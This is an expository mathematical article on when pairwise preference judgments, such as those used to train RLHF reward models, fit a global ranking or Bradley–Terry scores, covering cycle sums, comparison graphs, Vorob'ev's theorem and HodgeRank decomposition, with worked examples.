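# Whether pairwise preference judgments admit a consistent global ranking, and when they do not

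## What a consistent ranking means when options are compared in pairs

In pairwise comparison, a judge, who may be a person or an AI system, sees two options at a time and picks the better one. Researchers have used it to rank wines, typefaces, universities and academic journals, and AI developers now use it to find out which answers people want from a chatbot. The task is easy for the judge, who does not have to keep a long list in mind or put a number on quality. It is harder to combine many separate choices into one ranking of all the options, or into one score for each option. Some sets of choices allow no such ranking, and others allow a ranking but no suitable scores.

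An annotator making a pairwise judgment might read a user's question to a chatbot and two candidate answers side by side, then mark the answer she would rather have received. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of such judgments, two different models wrote the answers to each prompt, and three to five annotators judged each sample independently. Some projects let annotators record more than a choice between the two. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early experiment of this kind, judges compared two short clips of an AI system's behaviour. Besides choosing one, they could call the clips equally good, which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case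 the researchers left the pair out of the dataset.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a chatbot on pairwise choices, adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The developer therefore needs a score for every answer, including answers that no annotator has read. Readers of a public chatbot leaderboard similarly need a ranking, because they want to know which model comes first and have no use for several hundred separate results.

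### Comparison graphs and win graphs

Suppose annotators judge three answers to the same question, A, B and C. The comparison graph has a point for each option and an edge between any two options that somebody compared. The win graph has an arrow from option i to option j when i beat j. A win can mean a single label or the majority of several labels on the same pair. One has to state which, because majorities can contradict one another even when no annotator contradicts themselves.

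A loop is any closed path in the comparison graph, regardless of the outcomes. If the annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the graph is a path, and comparing C with A closes it into a loop. A graph without loops is a forest, and a connected forest is a tree. A preference cycle is a directed cycle in the win graph, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Every preference cycle runs along a loop, but a loop need not contain a preference cycle. The three edges of a triangle can point in eight ways, of which two form cycles and six agree with a ranking. The choice of which pairs to compare therefore determines the loops in the data, while the annotators' judgments determine whether a given loop contains a preference cycle.

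### Log odds, scores and reward models

A ranking uses only which option wins each pair. Scores also use how often it wins, a probability that a single label cannot provide. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A judge who picked her favoured answer 80% of the time on every pair, independently each time, would agree with herself at the same rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The "slightly better" judgments were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. P(A over B) is therefore the proportion of many judgments that favour A. These judgments may come from one person on many occasions or from many people, and the difference affects what a contradiction means.

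If one option beats another with probability p, its log odds of winning are log(p/(1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. A probability of 1/2 gives 0. A probability of 2/3 gives log 2, about 0.69, because the favoured option wins twice as often as it loses, and a probability of 0.9 gives log 9, about 2.20. Swapping the two options flips the sign.

The Bradley–Terry model is the standard link between such probabilities and scores. Each option i has a score $r_i$, and

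$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

so that the log odds of a comparison equal the difference of the two scores. If A scores log 2 above B, and B scores log 2 above C, then A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three. The model then leaves no freedom about the remaining pair. The differences add up to log 4, and A must beat C four times in five. Only differences count here, and adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way: the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

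In 1785, Condorcet described how majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a ranking. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model of comparative judgment based on the normal distribution in 1927. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the logistic version to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it was named after them. The normal and logistic versions usually give very similar fits.

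A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Developers usually train it on preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. When the annotator preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, the loss on that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, about 0.13 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 2, and about 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Training minimizes the average loss over the dataset, which raises the rewards of preferred responses and lowers the others until the predicted probabilities are as close to the observed proportions as one reward per response allows.

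InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, is the best-known example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its developers treated the difference between two responses' rewards as the log odds that a human labeler would prefer one to the other. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking counted as a comparison. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged the loss over them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without this averaging, prompts with more responses would also have contributed more to the total loss. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the loss, so the developers fixed the constant by convention,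 setting the mean reward of the labelers' own demonstrations to zero.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

A set of comparisons can be consistent in any of three senses. Ordinal consistency means that some ranking places i above j whenever the majority preferred i to j. Score consistency means that the options can be given scores whose differences equal the log odds on every compared pair. Population consistency means that there is a probability distribution over rankings in which, for each pair, the rankings that place i above j have a total probability of P(i over j). This would hold if each comparison were made by a judge drawn at random from a population in which every judge has their own ranking.

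Three options are enough to tell these properties apart. Each row of the table is a separate imaginary dataset.

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | One ranking fits the majorities | Bradley–Terry scores fit | A mixture of rankings fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | yes | no | no |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | no | no | yes |
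| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | no | no | no |

No other combination of answers can occur, because score consistency implies the other two. If scores exist, sorting the options by score gives the ranking. The scores also yield a crowd of judges, in which each judge picks a top option with probability proportional to $e^{r_i}$, then picks the next from the remaining options by the same rule, until all are ranked. These rankings place i above j with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the same procedure, which they call the Luce model, to simulate a population of labelers.

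The row with 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 is Condorcet's paradox. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so any ranking goes against at least one of these majorities. No Bradley–Terry scores fit these probabilities either. The score differences cancel around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, so the log odds would have to add up to zero, but they add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. This total is called the cycle sum. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that on a connected comparison graph, Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when the cycle sum is zero on every loop. Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent rule for three options without logarithms. The product of the probabilities in one direction around the triangle must equal the product in the other direction, but here the products are 8/27 and 1/27.

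But three voters, each with a consistent ranking, can produce exactly these numbers. Suppose their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third voters place A above B, the first and second place B above C, and the second and third place C above A.

The three voters can also be the same person on different occasions. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places on campus, thirty times for each pair. She picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. The student begins to doubt her rationality, but she teaches in three buildings on three different days and always picks the place nearer to that day's classroom, so each choice follows a consistent ranking by distance.

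This explanation fails if each 2/3 becomes 0.7. Any one ranking satisfies at most two of the three relations "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for any crowd of judges with rankings, the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they would add up to 2.1.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. All three majorities agree with the ranking ABC, but no set of scores in the logistic model gives these percentages. The log odds are log 1.5 for each of the first two pairs, so they would have to be 2 log 1.5 for the third, which means A would beat C about 69% of the time. Any other model in which a larger score gap means a higher chance of winning also fails, because A's lead over C is larger than its lead over B, so A would have to beat C more than 60% of the time. A group of judges who each have a consistent ranking can still produce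 these percentages. For example, 55 of 100 judges could rank the options ABC, 35 CBA, 5 BCA and 5 CAB.

The remaining row, with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, also comes from Regenwetter and colleagues, who attribute it to a second adviser. A person who is nearer to A than to B on 90% of days, and nearer to B than to C on 90% of days, must be nearer to A than to C on at least 80% of days. This adviser chooses A over C on only 70%, so he is not choosing by distance. Checking the majorities alone would not reveal this, because they fit the ranking A, B, C.

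Papers on reward models sometimes differ in what they mean by a reward that represents human preferences. For Liu and colleagues, a reward captures a set of preferences if it is always higher for the response that the majority prefers. They prove that, when there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Xing requires the differences in reward to reproduce the log odds. In the example with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55, a suitable reward exists by the first criterion but not by the second. Preference cycles fail both criteria because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) observes, a Bradley–Terry reward that ranks one response above a second, and the second above a third, must also rank the first above the third.

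The right criterion depends on what the scores are for. An order is enough to pick the best of several answers. Standard RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the size of the gaps between scores also affects the result.

### Weak stochastic transitivity

Psychologists usually state the ordinal condition directly in terms of probabilities, under the name weak stochastic transitivity. It holds if, for all options x, y and z,

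$$P(x \text{ over } y) \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P(y \text{ over } z) \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ imply } \ P(x \text{ over } z) \ge \tfrac12.$$

When judges have compared every pair and no pair is tied, weak stochastic transitivity is the same as ordinal consistency. When there are ties, it is somewhat stricter. If A ties with B and B ties with C, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to tie with C. Ordinal consistency also allows a 60% majority for A over C, because a ranking with A above C agrees with that majority.

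The condition counts a probability of 0.500001 the same as a probability of 1, which Regenwetter and colleagues criticize. They object mainly that researchers, since Amos Tversky's experiments of 1969, have often taken a cycle in a person's majority choices as evidence that the person has cyclic preferences. The first adviser violates weak stochastic transitivity even though she never holds a cyclic preference. If no pair is tied, a violation does establish that no single ranking agrees with all the majorities, but determining whether the judges held cyclic preferences requires a separate test.

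Consistency of any kind also doesn't guarantee that the judges were right. Suppose annotators prefer concise answers, and each answer has a fixed bonus for concision, so the preference shifts the log odds of every comparison by the difference between the two answers' bonuses. Xing shows that if the comparisons were score-consistent without this preference, they remain so with it. Every cycle sum is still zero, and the fitted scores include the concision bonus along with whatever else the annotators valued.

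### The order of work

For a real dataset, it makes sense to examine the comparison graph before looking at any outcomes, because the graph determines which contradictions are possible. If it has loops, one can look for preference cycles in the win graph and compute the cycle sums. These sums will almost never be exactly zero, since every proportion comes from a limited number of labels, and even judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly will sometimes produce a preference cycle by chance. One therefore has to check whether the inconsistencies are larger than chance would explain. If they are not, fitting a single set of scores is reasonable. Otherwise, one has to decide whether a ranking alone is enough or whether another summary, such as a mixture of rankings or the pairwise probabilities themselves, serves the purpose better.

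## Why comparisons that form a tree always fit a ranking

If the comparison graph has no loops, there is always a ranking that agrees with every majority, a set of scores that reproduces the log odds, and a population of judges, each with a ranking, that would give the observed probabilities. The proofs are short, and they construct the ranking, the scores and the population. They assume one outcome, or one probability, for each pair. When two labels on the same pair disagree, no ranking agrees with both, even on a tree, so the win graph in this section uses majorities.

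### A ranking for any outcomes

Every preference cycle runs along a loop, so a forest cannot contain one. We now show that a win graph without preference cycles always has a ranking. Such a graph has at least one unbeaten option. If every option had been beaten, we could start anywhere and keep stepping to an option that beat the current one. With finitely many options, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, and the steps since that visit would form a preference cycle. To build the ranking, we put an unbeaten option first, delete it, and repeat with the options that remain. Each option enters the ranking only after every option that beat it, so the ranking agrees with every result.

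A simpler method is to build the ranking one option at a time. Every tree with two or more points has a leaf, a point with only one edge, so one can build any tree by adding one leaf at a time. Each new option therefore has a result against only one of the options already in the ranking. It goes directly above that option if it won and directly below if it lost. If they tied, either order will do. Suppose B beat A, C beat B, and B beat D. Starting from A, the ranking grows to BA, then CBA, then CBDA.

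If the comparisons contain even one loop, a ranking is no longer guaranteed to fit, because no ranking fits when each option on the loop beats the next all the way round. *Conditional independence and graphical models for rankings* (2026) uses this argument in a more general setting to prove that a directed cycle among comparison variables always allows an outcome that no ranking fits.

### Scores from paths

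On a tree, exactly one path connects any two options. To find Bradley–Terry scores, give one option the score 0 and walk outwards from it. At each step from option i to option j, subtract the log odds that i beats j:

$$r_j = r_i - \log\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)}.$$

Suppose A beats B two times in three, C beats B four times in five, and C beats D nine times in ten. If A's score is set to 0, B's score is −log 2, or about −0.69. C is log 4 above B, at about 0.69, and D is log 9 below C, at about −1.50. These scores match all three observed probabilities exactly. They also predict that C should beat A two times in three and A should beat D nine times in eleven, although nobody compared those pairs.

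Once the first score in a tree is chosen, the comparisons determine all the others. A forest of separate trees needs a starting value for each tree. Raising every score in one tree by 10 doesn't change the fit, so the comparisons contain no information about how options in different trees compare. The method requires every probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a unanimous result has infinite log odds, which no finite scores can match.

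Some researchers replace the scores with positive weights $e^{r_i}$, whose ratios give the odds. The free additive constant in the scores then becomes a common factor in the weights. A spanning tree connects every option using only pairs that the judges compared, and *Combinatorial and Sampling Approaches to Determining the Priority Vector* (2026) calls it a "minimally sufficient" structure for finding the weights. For n options it has n − 1 edges, and removing any of them would split the options into two groups with no edge between them.

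### A population for any probabilities

We can build a population of judges with rankings by creating one judge at a time. For each judge, we draw a winner on every edge independently, with i beating j with probability P(i over j). The comparison graph has no loop, so the winners never form a preference cycle and at least one ranking fits them. We give the judge any such ranking. Repeating this procedure produces a population in which i ranks above j with exactly the required probability.

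Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and nobody compares A with C. One draw for each compared pair can come out in four ways.

| Winners drawn | Probability | Rankings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | 0.81 | ABC |
| A over B, C over B | 0.09 | ACB or CAB |
| B over A, B over C | 0.09 | BAC or BCA |
| B over A, C over B | 0.01 | CBA |

Between 81% and 99% of the judges prefer A to C, depending on which rankings one picks in the middle two rows. If the two results can depend on each other, the range widens to 80–100%.

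This procedure fails on a triangle because some combinations of draws form a preference cycle, which no ranking fits. A different procedure may still work, as it does for Condorcet's three voters.

### Vorob'ev's theorem

Probability theory has a more general result about when distributions for overlapping groups of variables can all come from one joint distribution. Suppose one survey asks people about their education and income, and another asks about education and health. Each gives the joint distribution of two variables, and the surveys agree where they overlap if they find the same distribution of education. The question is whether a single joint distribution of all three variables could have produced both surveys.

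Nikolai Vorob'ev answered this in 1962. His theorem, as stated in *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (Barbosa, 2014), is that distributions on groups of variables that agree where the groups overlap always extend to a joint distribution if and only if the pattern of groups is acyclic. A pattern is acyclic if nothing is left after repeatedly deleting any variable that belongs to only one group and discarding any group that lies inside another. When every group is a pair, deleting such a variable removes a leaf from a graph, and the acyclic patterns are exactly the forests.

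The construction is easiest to see on a chain. Given a distribution for A and B and another for B and C, multiply them and divide by the distribution of the variable they share:

$$P(a,b,c) = \frac{P(a,b)\,P(b,c)}{P(b)},$$

with the value 0 wherever P(b) is 0. This is the same as drawing a and b from the first distribution, then drawing c from the second distribution among the cases that have the same b. Adding up over all values of c gives back P(a,b), and adding up over a gives back P(b,c), because the two distributions agree about B. To attach a fourth variable D to C, multiply by P(c,d) and divide by P(c). Budroni, Miklin and Chaves (2016), in *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals*, sketch a proof for all acyclic patterns along these lines. They put the groups in an order where each new group overlaps the earlier ones only inside a single earlier group, then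 attach them one by one.

The division is needed because the product alone would count B twice. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, give a small example in which multiplying without dividing produces a distribution that doesn't match the original ones. They also show that the formula gives the joint distribution with the highest entropy of all those that fit. This distribution makes A and C independent once B is known.

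Three pairwise distributions that form a triangle can agree on their overlaps and still have no joint distribution. Let A, B and C each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose that A always equals B, B never equals C, and A always equals C. This adds probabilities to an example from Atserias and Kolaitis. The pairwise distributions agree on their overlaps because each variable has the same distribution in both of its pairs. But if A equals both B and C, then B must equal C, so no joint distribution exists. This problem arises only because nobody observes all three variables together. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (Xu and Cabello, 2018) can treat triangles as harmless because in its setting the data already include the joint distribution of all three variables.

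### From values to comparisons

Vorob'ev's theorem does not apply directly to preference data. To connect them, suppose each option has a random value and the judge picks the option with the larger value. The theorem requires the full joint distribution of the two values in each pair, but a comparison reveals only which value is larger, so one has to supply the rest of the distribution before using the theorem.

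This is always possible on a forest when the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Let each option's value be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For an edge on which i beats j with probability p, set j's value to i's value plus p, and subtract 1 if the total reaches 1 or more. Then j's value is also uniform, and i has the larger value exactly when 1 is subtracted, which happens with probability p. Each option has the same distribution on all its edges, so the pair distributions agree where they overlap, and Vorob'ev's construction joins them. Sorting the options by value gives each judge's ranking.

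When this method is applied with 2/3 on both edges of the chain from A to B to C, C's value is A's value plus 4/3, with the whole-number part dropped. Adding 1/3 instead of 4/3 would give the same value, so A beats C only one time in three. The population reproduces Condorcet's paradox, even though the two compared pairs alone fit the ranking ABC.

Comparison probabilities specify less than full pair distributions, so they are easier to satisfy on a loop. Atserias and Kolaitis's triangle of pair distributions has no joint distribution, but many, though not all, sets of comparison probabilities on a triangle come from a population of rankings.

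In 1983, the database researchers Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis independently found the same condition. They proved that tables which agree on their shared columns always come from one large table exactly when the pattern of columns is acyclic. According to Atserias and Kolaitis, who proved a common generalization, the four apparently did not know of Vorob'ev's work. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) shows that the same condition holds for tables that record how many times each row occurs. For such tables, a computer can check whether one large table exists in polynomial time if the pattern is fixed and acyclic. For a fixed cyclic pattern the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Consistency of Relations over Monoids* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2023) attaches other kinds of values to the rows and shows that acyclicity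 remains necessary but is sufficient only for some kinds.

### Existence, uniqueness and testability

More than one ranking can fit the same tree. If A beats B, C and D, and nobody compares the other three with each other, A must come first, but B, C and D can follow in any of six orders. A tree determines the whole ranking only when the wins form a single chain. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, the only ranking that fits is A, B, C, D.

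Bradley–Terry scores usually break such ties. If A beats B 60% of the time and C 55% of the time, C scores higher than B because it lost to A less often. That order comes from the model, and a direct comparison could contradict it. In the earlier three-option example, A has the same two results, but the judges prefer B to C 60% of the time. Scores fitted only to A's two comparisons would match them perfectly and still rank B and C in the wrong order.

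That example compares all three pairs, so dropping any one comparison leaves a spanning tree. Dropping A versus C gives the ranking ABC, dropping B versus C gives ACB, and dropping A versus B gives BAC. Each tree fits its own two comparisons exactly, but the three rankings differ. With four options and all six pairs there are 16 spanning trees, and with ten options and all pairs there are 100 million. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (2017) proves that averaging the scores from every spanning tree gives the least-squares fit to all the log odds. In the three-option example, the averaged scores give the ranking ABC, with A about 0.20 above B and B about 0.20 above C.

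Uniqueness is also different from testability, which requires that some possible outcome would count against the model. The inconsistency of Regenwetter and colleagues' second adviser showed only in how often he chose A over C. If the student had never offered him that pair, his choices would have looked consistent in all three senses, whatever the other two results were. Even a judge who tossed a coin for every pair would look consistent if the pairs compared formed a tree.

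Comparisons that form a tree also cannot show whether the model's formula is right. The adviser's other two results are 90% for A over B and 90% for B over C. The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's normal model both fit these results exactly, but Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, while Thurstone's model predicts 99.5%. A population of rankings allows anything from 80% to 100%, and a ranking alone gives no percentage.

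The number of independent loops in a comparison graph measures how much there is to test:

$$\text{independent loops} = \text{edges} - \text{points} + \text{connected components}.$$

With no edges, every option is its own component, so the formula gives 0. We can then build the graph by adding its edges one at a time. An edge between two separate components raises the number of edges by 1 and lowers the number of components by 1, so the value stays the same. An edge between options that already have a path between them closes a loop and raises the value by 1. The formula therefore gives 0 for a forest and at least 1 for any other graph.

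A triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 independent loop. Four options with all six pairs compared have 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 independent loops. The graph contains seven loops in total, four triangles and three squares, but the cycle sums of three of the triangles determine those of the other four loops, which therefore add no conditions on the scores. A preference dataset with two responses per prompt and no response shared between prompts has no loops, however many prompts it contains.

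Physicists use Vorob'ev's theorem to identify experiments with the same limitation. In tests of quantum nonlocality, they look for measurement results that no single joint distribution could explain. Budroni and colleagues point out that a classical explanation always exists when the measurements overlap in an acyclic pattern, so an experiment can detect nonlocality only if the pattern contains a cycle.

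### How errors add up along a path

So far the probabilities have been exact, but in practice each one is estimated from a limited number of labels. If n independent labels on a pair each favour one option with probability p, the estimated log odds have a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)), provided n is reasonably large. For an evenly matched pair with 100 labels, the variance is about 0.04 and the standard error about 0.2.

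On a tree, the estimated difference between two scores is the sum of the estimated log odds along the path between them. When the labels on different pairs are independent, the variances also add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) \approx \sum_{e \text{ on the path}} \frac{1}{n_e\,p_e(1-p_e)},$$

where $n_e$ is the number of labels on edge e and $p_e$ the probability that one of its options wins. The standard error therefore grows with the square root of the path's length if the edges are equally precise.

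Suppose a developer collects 10,000 labels on 101 equally good answers, spread evenly over 100 pairs. If the pairs form a chain, the answers at the two ends are 100 edges apart, and their estimated difference has a variance of 4 and a standard error of 2. An error of that size would make one appear to beat the other 88% of the time. If the developer instead uses the same number of labels to compare every other answer with a single reference answer, any two answers are at most two edges apart, and the standard error of their estimated difference is at most about 0.28. Neither design can reveal an inconsistency, because both are trees.

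The second design works well only if the reference answer is reasonably evenly matched with the others. If it wins 99% of its comparisons, the variance on each edge is about 25 times as large as for an even match. A chain of similar answers may then give more precise comparisons between answers that are close together on it.

The arrangement of comparisons also matters when a neural network estimates the scores. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, derive bounds on a reward model's generalization that depend on both the size and the structure of the preference dataset.

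Comparing the two ends of the chain directly would close a loop. With 100 labels, the direct estimate would have a variance of 0.04, a hundredth of the variance along the chain. The developer could also check whether the direct estimate agrees with the sum of the other 100, but would detect only a very large inconsistency, because the cycle sum includes the errors from every edge and has a standard error of about 2. A triangle with the same number of labels per pair has a standard error of about 0.35, so the developer could detect much smaller inconsistencies.

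## How to check comparisons that contain loops

When a comparison graph has loops, the outcomes determine whether any ranking or set of scores fits. Suppose for now that there is no sampling error, so every majority and probability is exact. The test for a ranking needs only the majorities, while the test for scores needs the log odds. Both tests are quick, but they have to cover the whole graph because checking only triangles can miss a contradiction.

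### Sorting the win graph

Repeatedly removing an option that no remaining option beats always produces a ranking on a tree. On other graphs, the same procedure, called topological sorting, tests whether a ranking exists. If it removes every option, the order of removal is a ranking that agrees with every majority. If it stops early, every remaining option has lost to another remaining option, so some of them form a preference cycle. The running time is proportional to the number of options plus the number of comparisons.

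Suppose A beats B and E, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B and E. The sort places A first, then stops because each remaining option has lost to another remaining option: B to D, C to B, D to C, and E to D. B, C and D form a preference cycle. E is not on the cycle, but the sort can't place it because it lost to D.

Two options belong to the same strongly connected component if a chain of wins leads from each to the other. In the example, the components are {A}, {B, C, D} and {E}. Every preference cycle stays inside one component. Every win inside a component is part of a cycle, because a chain of wins leads back from the loser to the winner. A ranking therefore fits all the majorities if and only if every component contains a single option.

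Even when no ranking fits, we can keep every conflict within a component. If we treat each component as one item, the win graph has no cycles, so topological sorting can put the components in order. Any ranking that places A first and E last can contradict only the majorities among B, C and D.

### Triangles when judges have compared every pair

Suppose judges have compared every pair of options and no pair is tied. If the preferences contain a cycle, they also contain one of length three.

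To prove this, suppose a shortest preference cycle has four or more options, with A beating B and B beating C along it. Judges have also compared A with C. If C beat A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three options. If A beat C, leaving out B gives a cycle with one option fewer. In both cases there is a shorter cycle, so the original cycle was not a shortest one, which is a contradiction.

One can count the cyclic triangles without looking at them individually. A triangle that fits a ranking has exactly one option that beat both of the others, and a cyclic triangle has none. An option with w wins beat both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 triangles. With n options, the number of cyclic triangles is therefore

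$$\binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

A ranking fits all the comparisons if and only if every option has a different number of wins. For example, four options with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins have no cyclic triangles, while four with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins have two. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov trace this kind of consistency measure to Kendall and Smith in 1940.

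The result fails if there are ties. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A ties with C and B ties with D. The four options form a preference cycle, but no three of them do, because every triangle includes a tie. Checking for weak stochastic transitivity still detects the problem. B beats C and C ties with A, so the condition requires B to beat or tie with A, but A beats B.

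### Triangles when pairs are missing

Each triangle test involves only three options, so when some pairs have not been compared, passing every test does not guarantee a global ranking. Suppose judges compare only A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. These comparisons contain no triangle to test. But if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, no ranking fits all four judgments.

The same thing can happen on a graph with many triangles. If we add an option H that beats all four members of the ring, the graph has four triangles, each made up of H and two neighbours on the ring. No triangle is cyclic, because H beats both of the other options in it, but the ring is still a preference cycle.

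The proof for complete comparisons needs only a chord, which is a comparison between two options that are not neighbours on the cycle. Whichever option won, the chord splits off a shorter preference cycle. So if every loop of four or more options has a chord and there are no ties, checking the triangles is enough. If some such loop has no chord, its results can form a preference cycle even though no triangle is cyclic, as long as the options outside the loop follow a ranking among themselves and beat every loop member they meet.

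Topological sorting is generally better than checking triangles for the ordinal test, because it only has to go through the pairs. With 1,000 options, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triangles. Triangles are more useful for showing a contradiction, because three results are easier to inspect than a cycle of forty.

### Testing for scores

Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when the cycle sum is zero on every loop. One direction is immediate, because score differences cancel around any loop.

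For the other direction, choose a spanning tree of a connected comparison graph and work out scores along it, starting from any option. These scores match every comparison in the tree. Each comparison outside the tree closes exactly one loop with it. If that comparison is between i and j, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the log odds that i beats j, the cycle sum on the loop is

$$\ell_{ij} + (r_j - r_i),$$

because the log odds along the tree from j back to i add up to the difference of their scores. The sum is zero exactly when the scores also reproduce $\ell_{ij}$. If all these sums are zero, the scores fit every comparison. If the graph has several components, the argument applies to each of them separately.

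The proof shows that one test is necessary for each comparison outside the tree, so the number of tests equals the number of independent loops. With ten options and all 45 pairs, 36 tests are enough to check more than 550,000 loops. Xing's comparison graph of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, has 32 models and 74 pairs. A spanning tree uses 31 of those pairs, and the other 43 each need a test.

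For example, in a ring of four options, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, each with log odds 0.8, or 69% of the time. A also beats D, with log odds 0.4, or 60% of the time. The ranking ABCD fits every majority. For the score test, the tree A–B–C–D gives the scores 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. With these scores, A should beat D with log odds 2.4, or 92% of the time, which is 2.0 higher than the observed log odds. This difference equals the cycle sum, 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4. Because the sum is not zero, no set of scores fits all four comparisons.

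The failed test does not show which comparison is wrong. If we leave B–C out of the tree instead of A–D, the scores are 0.4 for C, 0 for A, −0.4 for D and −0.8 for B. These scores match every comparison except B–C, where they predict that C wins 77% of the time, although B won 69%. The discrepancy is again 2.0, but every option has changed position in the ranking. If the probabilities are estimates, we also need to check whether a cycle sum of this size could be due to chance.

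The test can also be done without logarithms, by checking that the odds around each loop multiply to 1. In the example they multiply to $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, compare this rule to trading goods at fixed exchange rates. Prices that match the rates exist exactly when no trader can profit by exchanging goods around a loop. As on a tree, all the probabilities must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

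### The score part and the cyclic part

When some cycle sum is not zero, one can still ask how much of the data a set of scores explains. Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye developed a method for this that became known as HodgeRank. It accepts several measures of preference, including average differences in ratings, but for the Bradley–Terry model the relevant one is the log odds. The method chooses the scores that minimize

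$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\big(\ell_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and the weight $w_{ij}$ is usually the number of comparisons on the pair. The fitted differences $r_i - r_j$ are the score part of the log odds, and the remainder $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic part. At the minimum, no change to a single score can improve the fit, so for every option i

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,c_{ij} = 0.$$

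The weighted remainder therefore behaves like water in a closed system of pipes, with as much flowing into each option as out of it.

In the ring example with equal weights, each option has only two comparisons, so the remainder must be the same on all four edges. The score part adds up to zero around the ring, so the remainder must account for the whole cycle sum of 2.0, or 0.5 on each edge.

| Comparison | Log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
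|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C over D | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D over A | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Sum of squares | 2.08 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The scores are 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.3 for C and 0 for D. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total, and 48% of that total is cyclic. If the last column were a dataset of its own, each option would beat the next, and D would beat A, with log odds of 0.5, or about 62% of the time. The method would then give all four options the same score, so the score part would be zero.

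Unequal weights change the split. If judges had compared A and D four times as often as each of the other pairs, the remainder would be about 0.15 on the A-D edge and 0.62 on each of the others. The cycle sum would still be 2.0, but the gap between A's and D's scores would shrink from 0.9 to about 0.55. The fitted scores therefore depend on how often judges compared each pair, as well as on their preferences. When the cyclic part is large, the scores can put two options in the wrong order even if some ranking fits every majority.

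If judges compared all pairs equally often, each option's fitted score is the sum of its log odds against all the other options, divided by the number of options. Jiang and colleagues identify this as a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each position in a voter's ranking. Their method extends it to data with missing pairs.

### Triangles and longer loops in the cyclic part

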